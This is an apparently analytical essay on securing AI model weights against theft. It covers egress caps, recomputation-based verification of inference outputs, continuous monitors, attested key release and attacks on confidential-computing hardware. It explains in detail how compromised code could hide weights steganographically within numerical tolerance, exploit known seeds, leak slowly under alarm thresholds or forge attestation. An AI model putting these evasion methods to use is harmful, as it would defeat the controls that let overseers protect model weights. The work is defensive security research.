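The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would make physical enforcement mandatory. Its rule SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", adapts a control from NIST's catalogue that requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and test whether they can. The draft adds a hardware-enforced limit on outbound data from weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. The organization sets the limit based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, so that a theft would take those attackers unacceptably long. The draft also requires monitoring, but the hardware limit has to hold even if monitoring fails.

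The draft proposes several ways to stay under the limit. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move inside the enclave. Other outputs can be reduced before they leave, for example by combining results or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A model inside the enclave could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

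Thiergart and colleagues state that the rule assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the organization needs other controls.

For a large public service, the assumption looks doubtful. Greenblatt considers it reasonably likely that the total data leaving an AI company's servers is similar in scale to the weights of its best model. Brown and colleagues' figures are also similar in scale, with 100 million users receiving 3 terabytes of text a day from a 3.6-terabyte model. A cap high enough for that text would let an attacker who could use the whole allowance send out a full uncompressed copy of the weights in 29 hours. If the service sent each user one image a day, its outbound data would equal 42 copies a day.

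The assumption is easier to defend for the systems the draft standard is written for. Its main use case is a developer whose models do AI research internally, and its SL5 network has no external connections and serves no public users. The laboratory's inference server falls in between. Its users receive 45 gigabytes of text a day, so the 2-terabyte checkpoint equals 44 days of output, but a copy compressed fourteen-fold equals only about three days.

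### Training across sites and copying checkpoints

Some legitimate transfers are as large as the weights. Processors that train one model together must repeatedly exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to each weight. If the laboratory's model has one trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full set is also 2 terabytes. Two sites that exchanged one uncompressed set a day would need 185 Mbit/s, more than 18 times the inference server's cap, and ordinary training exchanges gradients far more often.

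A laboratory could treat both sites as one protected environment, with a fast encrypted link between them and strict limits on every other connection. The link has one fixed destination, so an attacker who used it would only move the weights from one guarded site to the other. But protecting the weights then depends on the outbound limits at both sites, and the attacker can choose the site with the weaker limits.

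Thiergart and colleagues don't accept this arrangement for weight enclaves. They would require each enclave to stay within one facility, with no direct network link to another, and transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may rule out training across distant sites. A speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites once a day on physical drives. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link well enough against the most capable states.

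Copying a finished checkpoint to a backup site is easier to handle because it happens rarely. At 10 Mbit/s the laboratory's backup would take 18.5 days, so staff will be tempted to lift the cap for an hour. Compromised code could then copy out the weights in 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. It would be safer to run the backup as a separate job that handles only encrypted files, has no key to them, and can write to a single destination. With per-job identity, the laboratory can raise the cap for that job without raising it for the five jobs that hold usable weights.

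### Large fleets and slow leaks

A limit on each machine can still leave a weak limit overall. If the laboratory ran 100 copies of its inference server and allowed each 10 Mbit/s, the fleet could send 1 Gbit/s. An attacker whose poisoned library ran in every copy could have each send a different part of the weights and extract the whole checkpoint in 4.4 hours uncompressed, or in 19 minutes at fourteen-fold compression. The 10 Mbit/s cap therefore has to apply to the whole fleet. Giving all the copies the same workload identity helps because the gateway can then count their traffic together.

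Logs, error reports and software update requests from different jobs may each be too small to notice, so the laboratory also needs to measure all the data that leaves the cluster.

Customer sessions are the hardest channel to close. A reader's comment on Greenblatt's post describes a 0.64-terabyte model that leaks 128 bytes per session. Stealing the whole model would take about 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, or about five months at a billion sessions a month.

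Destination limits reduce this risk by slowing the rate at which an attacker can collect the weights. If the inference server can send answers only to the customers who asked for them, the attacker has to collect the weights through accounts they control. In the estimates by Brown and colleagues, those accounts make up 0.2% of users and a tenth of their output carries hidden data, so the attacker can use only one part in 5,000 of the total output. With the same proportions, the laboratory's 1.5 million text users would give the attacker 9 megabytes a day, and collecting a copy of the weights compressed fourteen-fold would take about 44 years.

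That estimate assumes the attacker's accounts use the service no more than average. If each of the 3,000 accounts used it 100 times as much, the theft would take 160 days. Those accounts would also receive a fifth of everything the server sent, so a limit on each account would probably expose them. Workload identity can't help with this, because the traffic comes from the right job and customers' accounts are a separate system. A rate limit also can't distinguish an ordinary answer from one that carries a piece of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses that problem by checking the answers themselves.

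## Reviewing what weight-reading jobs send out

An egress limit doesn't depend on what the data contains, so compromised code can stay within the limit and still hide pieces of the weights in the inference server's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography.

Simple filters catch only crude attempts to send out weights. One searches for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits, and another flags text that a reference language model rates as very improbable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes both as a first defence that takes little compute but that a capable attacker can evade with natural-sounding text.

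### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the model, the request and the seed can therefore work out what the answer should have been. Rinberg and colleagues propose a scheme with four steps.

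1. The gateway between the inference server and its customers records each request, its answer, its seed, and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate machine, the verifier, draws a random sample of these records.
3. The verifier runs each request and its recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model. At every position, it uses the seed to compute which token the sampler should have picked.
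4. It scores how plausible each recorded token is, and security staff investigate large deviations.

The verifier reads the recorded answer instead of generating a new one because a single different token would change everything after it. Reading also takes less server time, since a server can process existing text three to ten times as fast as it can generate new text.

The verifier can't require an exact match. Processors round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports a calculation that yields 0 on one NVIDIA processor, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Such differences occasionally change which token the sampler picks. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens could change in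 this way. The verifier has to accept these changes, which leaves an attacker some room to hide data in the output.

### Leakage, false alarms and cost in the 2025 tests

Rinberg and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the inference server, can rewrite every answer, and has an accomplice among the customers. They exclude physical theft and side channels, such as signals in the timing of answers. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens.

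On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who stayed within the tolerance could send less than 0.5% of the maximum information the tokens could carry, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

The 0.5% is an upper bound on what the verifier would let through, and a real attacker would probably achieve less. But the 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who uses the full capacity of about 16 bits per token, which would turn the answers into gibberish that a simple filter could catch. The slowdown is smaller against an attacker who was already writing fluent text, and it also depends on the traffic. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured only 60- to 118-fold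 slowdowns when the requests weren't ordinary conversation.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a per-token rate below 10⁻² (1%), while the main text gives 0.01%. If false alarms occurred independently across tokens, an honest 500-token answer would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at a 1% rate and a 5% chance at a 0.01% rate.

Checking takes little compute because the required sample size depends on the share of altered answers and hardly at all on total traffic. If an attacker alters 1% of answers, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. At an assumed four bytes per token and 500 tokens per answer, the invented laboratory's 45 gigabytes of text a day is about 22 million answers, and 460 is about 0.002% of them. To include at least 100 altered answers with the same confidence, the verifier would need to sample 12,460.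 However few answers it checks, the verifier still needs enough hardware to hold the 2-terabyte model.

The verifier may miss an altered answer even if it is in the sample. It also raises false alarms. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, about 22 of the 460 answers would contain a false flag, so the laboratory can't shut down a server every time an answer is flagged. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags. They also tested only standard generation. Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, and some versions would give an attacker more room to hide data.

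The check would also catch faults in a laboratory's own servers, which may help justify running it. *DiFR* (2025), which uses the same kind of comparison to test service quality, reports almost perfect detection, within 300 tokens of output, of a model reduced to 4 bits per weight.

### Making inference exactly repeatable

Removing the numerical differences would leave an attacker no tolerance to exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results when the hardware model, software versions, number format and division of work among processors all stay the same. The number of requests in a batch can still affect the result, so either the verifier has to reproduce that number or the server has to keep it from changing the result.

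Estimates of how much repeatability slows a model vary widely. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 19.4 milliseconds for one generation step on a standard server, 88.4 milliseconds with the usual method for making results independent of the batch, and 32.6 milliseconds with their own method. Their method doesn't guarantee the same results across different hardware or software versions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes repeatable training and inference with minimal overhead, which suggests that a company can avoid most of the slowdown by designing its software for repeatability from the start.

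### Checking continuously

An alarm on single tokens will eventually go off on honest traffic if it is strict, and will miss an attacker who changes very little in each answer if it is lax. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this by accumulating evidence across answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the 2025 paper.

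Their verifier first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various kinds, then keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose one kind of mismatch appears in 20% of honest answers. The verifier might double the score after each answer that contains it and multiply the score by 0.75 after each answer that doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1,

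so the score has no tendency to rise. If compromised code pushed the share of mismatched answers to 40%, the average multiplier would be 1.25, and the score would typically pass 200 after about 50 answers.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score built this way has at most a 1-in-200 chance of reaching 200 while the server is honest, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. The actual method averages seven such scores and adjusts the multipliers as answers arrive. It also allows a 0.5% chance that the measured honest rates were too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the monitor's whole life. The 2025 method had no such guarantee.

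Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against two attackers. One attacker knew the seed, so it could make its changes look more like ordinary numerical noise. Each test run had 250 answers, and in every run the monitor caught the attacker who didn't know the seed.

| Model | Without the seed: leaked bits per token | Median answers until alarm | With the seed: leaked bits per token | Runs caught within 250 answers |
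|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

No honest run set off the alarm. By contrast, the 2025 classifier, set to alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, went off in at least 98% of honest runs and completely missed the attacker who lacked the seed. That alarm rule came from the later paper, so the comparison is a little unfair to the original scheme.

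The monitor did badly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, when the attacker had the seed. Honest answers from these two contained three to four times as many mismatched tokens as answers from the other two models, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to spot. Because only four models were tested, the paper doesn't conclude that the architecture is the cause. A laboratory would have to measure its own model on its own servers.

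Detection also depends on the size of the honest sample. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the honest rates from 125 answers per model. With so few, a mismatch that never appeared in the honest sample could still occur in up to 5.6% of honest answers. With 12,500 answers, that limit would fall to 0.06%. A commercial service could collect that many in minutes, so it could probably detect lower leakage than the tests did. However, the answers must come from a period when the server was certainly honest, or the monitor will treat an existing leak as normal.

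In the tests, every answer in an attack run carried hidden data. If the attacker's accounts made up 0.2% of the laboratory's users, a sample of all traffic would consist almost entirely of answers without hidden data, and the score would barely change. The laboratory could keep a separate score for each account or for each copy of the inference server, and giving each copy its own workload identity would help with scoring by copy. But if 100 independent scores each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%, so each score would need a stricter threshold.

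### A leak of 0.03 bits per token

The monitor never caught the attacker who leaked 0.03 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day would leak

0.03 × 1 trillion = 30 billion bits, or 3.75 gigabytes, a day.

Copying the laboratory's 2-terabyte checkpoint would take

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 3.75 gigabytes per day ≈ 533 days,

or about 33 days with sixteen-fold compression. The first figure might be long enough for the model to lose much of its value, but the second isn't.

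Both figures assume that the attacker can collect every answer. If the attacker controlled only 0.2% of the accounts and used them no more than average, stealing a compressed copy would take about 46 years. The laboratory's own service is also much smaller, at about 11 billion tokens a day, so even an attacker who collected all of its answers would need eight years to steal a compressed copy.

An attack that the monitor always catches could still leak a small secret first, such as an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker without the seed could have sent roughly 470 bits before the median alarm. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. The laboratory should therefore keep backup keys, signing keys and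 other long-lived secrets out of the inference server.

### Checkpoints, gradients, logs and research data

The outputs of the laboratory's other weight-reading jobs are harder to recompute. Reproducing a checkpoint means repeating the training behind it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a billion-weight model whose whole training run an auditor can replay and check bit for bit. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the work by rerunning only randomly chosen stretches between saved checkpoints. It rejects the run if the resulting weights differ from the saved ones by more than a set tolerance.

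Both methods test whether a checkpoint is genuine, which does little to protect the frontier model because a genuine checkpoint is what the attacker wants. The laboratory should not let a frontier checkpoint leave except as an encrypted backup. Recomputation is more useful for a file that the laboratory means to publish, such as its small speech model. If the same job reads the frontier weights and trains the speech model, compromised code could hide frontier data in the published file. Rerunning part of the training would reveal large changes, but the tolerance would again leave room for small ones. Training the speech model in a job that cannot read the frontier weights would remove the problem, and per-job identity would let the laboratory enforce that rule.

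Reproducing gradients takes a full training step, and there is too much data to review, so the laboratory has to rely on destination limits.

Logs are easier to control because the laboratory can decide what they contain. If the training run reports 20 numbers a minute, each rounded to three digits (about 10 bits), the reports can carry at most 36 kilobytes a day. At that rate, a checkpoint compressed fourteen-fold would take about 11,000 years to send out, compared with nearly two years under the egress cap alone, but a 256-bit key could still be sent within two minutes.

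A fixed format works only if it has no free text. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), a design that makes AI agents justify their actions in a structured form, restricts most fields to set labels and short identifiers. It keeps one free-text summary, and the paper acknowledges that its checks would not detect a new way of encoding data there. Error messages in an ordinary log create the same problem. The laboratory could send out an error code and keep the full message inside the cluster.

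Interpretability research is the hardest case because researchers often don't know in advance what they will want to look at. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a researcher would work inside the weight enclave, take out a chart or a table of averages, and leave the raw internal values behind. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave, which would slow exploratory work considerably.

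### Formats, quotas, staging areas and approval

| Control | What it stops | What can still get out | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Free text, attachments and extra fields | Data hidden in the permitted values | Training metrics and evaluation scores |
| Size quota | Bulk theft | Keys and other small secrets | Charts, tables and research summaries |
| Staging area | Immediate departure, before anyone can scan the file | Whatever the scans and reviewers miss | Models for release and larger datasets |
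| Human approval | Unexplained, misdirected or oversized transfers | Data hidden in plausible content | Rare or unusual transfers |

A quota has to limit total exports across all projects as well as exports from each one. If the laboratory lets one interpretability project export 100 megabytes a week, exporting a compressed checkpoint of 144 gigabytes would take 28 years. If 20 projects have the same allowance and compromised code can use them all, the export would take 17 months.

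A staging area is a separate system where files wait for inspection. Thiergart and colleagues specify one for data that enters the protected network. Software screens everything, and people review whatever it flags or can't classify. A laboratory could use the same arrangement for outgoing files. It should record a hash of each file on arrival and release the file only if the hash still matches, so that compromised code can't swap the contents after approval.

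### What a human reviewer can detect

People are good at judging whether a transfer makes sense. A reviewer can notice that a 40-gigabyte file is far too large for a set of charts, that an evaluation has no reason to send data to a new address, or that nobody on the project asked for the export. The reviewer can also call the person who made the request. Rinberg and colleagues recommend human review for questions like these, such as whether a flagged customer has an unusual but legitimate use.

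A reviewer can't see data hidden in plausible text or in the last digits of a table, and more training would not fix this. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that, if basic cryptography is secure, any efficient check can be evaded by some way of hiding messages that it flags barely more often than honest output. How much data such a message can carry depends on how unpredictable the honest output is. Recomputation helps because the seed makes the honest output almost entirely predictable, whereas a reviewer who sees only the finished text has nothing to compare it with.

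Volume is another obstacle. The laboratory's users receive 15 million pages a day. Reading them all would take more than 31,000 people, each reading one page a minute for eight hours a day.

Reviewers may also rely too heavily on automated checks. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* warns that a "verified" label can make people more confident even when the underlying facts are wrong. It recommends displaying failed checks prominently and measuring how often reviewers approve something unsafe. For the laboratory, a label such as "format valid, content not checked" would be safer than a green tick.

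### Trusting the verifier, the logs and the path between them

The verifier has to hold the frontier model, so it becomes the laboratory's sixth weight-reading job. It needs its own identity and a much tighter egress limit than the inference server's. Such a limit is feasible because the verifier only needs to send out its verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it almost completely, having a separate team run it, or using trusted hardware.

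The verifier must also be free of the compromise it is supposed to detect. But it has to reproduce the server's numerical results, and the easiest way to do that is to run the same container image. If that image contains a poisoned library, the library will run in the verifier too and can make it approve the leak. Using different software avoids this but produces more numerical differences, so the verifier has to tolerate more mismatches. An older version of the code, from before the attacker got in, is a possible middle ground if the laboratory knows when the attacker got in.

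The log has to contain what customers received, because compromised code could otherwise record a legitimate answer and send a different one. Workload identity doesn't prevent this, since the compromised server can sign a false record with a valid credential. The gateway should therefore write the log after the answer has left the server's control, and nobody should be able to edit or delete entries. The gateway should also refuse any outgoing message that doesn't correspond to a request.

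Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) go further in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which describes a design for verifying international AI agreements. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would record hashes of all traffic, and an auditor could later compare these with the data the operator provides. Recomputing answers can't detect signals hidden in the timing of traffic or in network headers, so the design also includes a gateway to remove them.

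The laboratory also needs to protect the seeds and the choice of sample. Rinberg and colleagues' basic threat model lets the outside accomplice choose seeds, but their detailed assumptions forbid it. The laboratory should follow the stricter version, because an attacker who can pick seeds, or retry until a convenient one comes up, can send information in answers that pass every check. It should generate seeds outside the inference server and limit retries. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest a separate sampler that hides the seed from the compromised code, and their results show how much difference that could make.

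Finally, the verifier must receive every record unchanged, and the attacker must not learn in advance which records will be checked. Otherwise, a compromised inference server could leak data only through answers whose records won't be checked. The gateway can sign and number each record so that the verifier can detect altered or missing ones. The verifier can choose its sample after the answers have gone out.

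## Releasing decryption keys only to approved code

Egress limits and output review both act after a job has loaded the weights. A laboratory can also act earlier by storing the weights encrypted and giving the decryption key only to code it has approved. This is called attested key release. It requires confidential computing, which runs code in hardware-isolated memory designed to prevent the machine's operator and host software from reading it, and attestation, which supplies hardware-signed evidence of what a machine is running.

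Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies both of these to AI inference servers. It presents a reference design and a list of threats, and does not describe a system Anthropic runs. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

### From encrypted file to usable weights

The steps below follow that design, with one addition: the key service in the invented laboratory also checks the job's workload identity.

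1. The laboratory encrypts the 2-terabyte checkpoint with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside the key service, and stores the locked data key beside the checkpoint.
2. The scheduler starts the inference server in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host software never holds.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are the measurement.
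4. The server creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and the public key.
5. The server sends this document, the locked data key and its workload credential to the key service. The messages pass through the host, which can carry them but not read them.
6. The key service checks the hardware's signature, looks for the measurement on its approved list, and confirms that this job may use this model. It also applies any other policy, such as refusing machines in debug mode.
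7. The key service unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it back.
8. The server recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the checkpoint inside the protected memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many models. The laboratory's frontier server and its speech server could therefore run identical code and have identical measurements, in which case the workload identity determines which model's key each server gets.

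Step 7 has to deliver the key only to the attested machine, which is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and in all seven an attacker could show the client a legitimate server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious machine. The problem affected systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems.

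Encrypting the data key to the public key in the signed document should defeat a simple relay, because a machine that only forwards messages can't decrypt the reply. It doesn't help if the attacker has taken the private key or can forge the document. A lab that builds its own key service should test it with a relayed document before using it to protect a frontier model's weights.

### Extending protection to the GPU

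For a large model, the protected environment must cover the CPU, the GPUs and the links between them, because GPUs do most of the computation and need the weights in their own memory.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential mode. The GPU starts in a protected state. The processor and GPU exchange encrypted data, as do GPUs connected by NVLink. The processor supplies evidence about the virtual machine, the GPU supplies a report about itself, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of evidence passes verification. NVLink encryption matters for a model too large for one GPU because Pattern Labs and Anthropic left links between GPUs out of their 2025 design.

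Traffic between separate machines needs its own protection, so *C8s* encrypts it with a form of TLS that includes attestation. Sardar's team found the relay problem in this family of protocols.

*C8s* describes NVIDIA's mode as encrypting the GPU's own memory, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the data there is unencrypted, though the GPU stops outsiders from reading it. A laboratory worried about someone opening the machine should assume that the weights in that memory are unencrypted.

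An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode has to be paired with a processor that supports confidential computing, and *C8s* bases trust in both on the processor. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models, requires the virtual machine to obtain evidence from the GPU before accepting the device.

The key service must also verify that both reports come from the same computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that did not. They presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU jobs with no protection.

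Companies already sell services built on these features. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that runs inference in a confidential virtual machine and uses an independent Intel service to check the evidence. This shows that the parts can work together in a commercial product, although keeping a customer's prompts private is a different goal from protecting a laboratory's weights.

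### What attestation adds to a workload credential

The table compares six attacks on the invented laboratory. The middle column assumes that the attacker faces no other control.

| What the attacker has | Per-job identity alone | With attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| A credential copied from the inference server | Can read the checkpoint | Gets an encrypted file and no key |
| Altered code running under the server's identity | Can read the checkpoint | Gets no key, because the measurement is wrong |
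| Administrator access to the host machine | Can read the weights in memory | Sees encrypted memory, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Control of the identity issuer | Can forge the server's credential | Still needs approved code on genuine hardware |
| A poisoned library in the approved image | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
| A usable bug in the running server | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |

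A stolen credential, altered code or a curious administrator is no longer enough to obtain the decryption keys. The fourth row also matters because control of the issuer defeated per-job identity altogether.

The third row has a caveat, because *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. A malicious host changes the chip's internal routing so that AMD's security processor reads and writes an attacker's device instead of memory. The start-up checks still pass even though critical protections were never set up. The host can then read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

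*SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors, in which privileged software recovers a protected machine's data from traces in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671. An administrator who can carry out such an attack on a vulnerable machine may see the weights, though ordinary access to the host still reveals nothing useful. The key service should therefore refuse to give keys to machines that lack current security updates.

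### Why a backdoor can pass the check

A measurement, like the image hash in an identity check, identifies code but does not show whether it is safe. If the laboratory approves an inference image that contains a poisoned library, the key service will find the image's measurement on its approved list and release the key, and the library will run alongside the decrypted weights.

Keeping the weights encrypted during the computation would avoid the problem. Homomorphic encryption allows this in principle by computing on encrypted numbers. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed, so the approved program needs access to the unencrypted weights.

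Code written in good faith may also contain bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to the code that parses users' input and to the small clients that connect to the key service and other systems. An attacker who controls the host can impersonate those other systems and send malformed replies. Flaws in the operating system or in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, would also endanger the weights.

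The measurement also covers only what was loaded at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug, or if the server downloads a plug-in or opens a model file that contains code. A laboratory can require the program to measure whatever it loads later, but that works only while the program itself has not been compromised.

Confidential computing can make an intrusion harder to spot. It blocks debugging and tracing from outside, so the laboratory's security tools on the host can't see inside the inference server. The laboratory has to run its monitoring inside the approved image, which adds code to it, or monitor the traffic that leaves the image.

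### Making the measurement worth checking

The assurance that a valid measurement provides to the key service depends on what the laboratory knew about the code when approving it. The approved hash could identify a small program that outsiders had reviewed line by line, or a large image that someone had assembled the night before.

Less code leaves fewer places to hide a backdoor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries needed to load the model, and auditing those libraries. Current GPU support adds more code because it uses a confidential virtual machine, which brings a whole operating system into the protected environment. The laboratory can still remove services the job doesn't use, such as remote login.

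A small, general-purpose loader also needs fewer updates. If the laboratory released a new image every week for each of its five weight-reading jobs, reviewers would have to approve 260 measurements a year, and they would soon be approving them out of habit. A loader that works for many models might change only a few times a year.

Reviewers also need to know that the source code they read produced the program the hardware measured. A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file from the same source, so one team can build and publish the image, and another can build it separately and check that the two match. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, building the container and packaging it for the protected environment. If that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools that compare the finished program with its source, though this gives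 weaker assurance.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2% yearly chance of secretly controlling any one build system. If the laboratory compares the output of two independent systems, both have to fall before a tampered image passes:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The comparison would help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, where the published package did not match its public source. It wouldn't help if both systems used the same poisoned library or tampered compiler, because they would produce the same compromised image. A 2016 security talk cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic showed that one set of build tools for protected programs was downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

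Independent review should be narrower than ordinary code review. Reviewers should check whether the program does anything with the weights that inference doesn't require, and find out why any code copies them into a log, an error report or a network buffer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the model's owner and the cloud provider to be able to audit the source, so that neither has to trust a program that only the other has read. Inside one company, the reviewer could come from a team that doesn't write or operate the server.

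Signing records who approved the code. Thiergart and colleagues would extend signing beyond the server's main program and the GPU's firmware to every small program that runs on the GPU. They would also keep checking attestation while the job runs, with logs that reveal tampering. A signature's value depends on how well the code was reviewed, so the laboratory's build system should not be able to approve its own output.

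Two people should therefore approve each new measurement. The attacker in October satisfied a two-person rule at LiteLLM with two stolen accounts, so each approver should use a physical key and confirm the measurement from a separate build. An approver who relies on a hash supplied by the person requesting the release adds little verification.

A measurement is nearly useless when the approved image allows interactive sessions. If the image contains a command line or a research notebook, the hardware can confirm which software started but not what the researcher will type into it. Debug mode is worse because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if the weights can be decrypted inside a debug-mode environment, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside it too.

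The laboratory's five weight-reading jobs suit this approach to different degrees. The inference server fits best because it runs the same program for weeks. The evaluation job could use a fixed program that accepts different test questions as data. Training and fine-tuning fit less well because their code may change daily. The interpretability researcher wants to write new code constantly, so either the researcher gives up interactive work or measuring the job's code provides little protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limited their design to inference, excluding training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

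### Who controls the key service

Anyone who can edit the approved list can add their own program to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's AWS account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key that protects them, changes one policy and decrypts the model. The two-person rule has to cover both edits to the policy and changes to who may edit it.

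The design considers three places for the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, and often supports attestation already | The provider, or a stolen administrator account, could bypass or change the policy |
| A separate machine that the laboratory controls | A stolen cloud account can't edit the policy | The laboratory must protect the keys and check attestation correctly itself |
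| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves that environment | Hard to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third location, because they call for a key generated and stored in isolated hardware.

The laboratory should log every key release. For a particularly dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an approved job has to start. An attacker with valid evidence could not request a key while the service was offline, but an inference server that crashed during that time would take longer to recover.

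### Removing approval

If the laboratory discovers a flaw in an approved image, it can delete the image's measurement from the list, and the key service will refuse the next job that presents it. Laboratories can easily forget to delete the measurement when they retire an image for ordinary reasons. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who "bring your own vulnerable enclave". They start an old image whose measurement is still on the list, exploit its known flaw, and obtain the key. If the laboratory approved 260 images a year and removed none, an attacker would need a flaw in only one of them.

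Deleting a measurement, like cancelling a credential, doesn't affect jobs that already hold the decrypted weights, so the laboratory has to stop those jobs too. It also has to assume that compromised code kept the data key, which is small enough to send out under almost any egress limit.

Changing the second key, which encrypts the data key, doesn't help in that case because the old data key still decrypts the old file. The laboratory has to encrypt the checkpoint again with a new data key and delete every copy encrypted with the old one. The encryption is quick, since reading the checkpoint takes only 200 seconds, but finding all the backups may take much longer.

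Changing the policy can't recall a decrypted copy that has left the cluster. A stolen encrypted copy is also a risk, because the thief can keep it in case the key leaks or the encryption fails. The storage policy should therefore still restrict the encrypted checkpoint to the five named jobs. If each job's copy were encrypted with a different data key, a key leaked by the interpretability job couldn't decrypt a stolen copy of the inference server's file.

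### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attested key release depends on the hardware accurately reporting what code it is running. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several times that someone with physical access to a server could falsify those reports using inexpensive equipment.

The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

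| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Extracts secrets from servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracts the keys that sign attestation, on newer DDR5 servers |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Forges attestation on Intel TDX with DDR5 memory |

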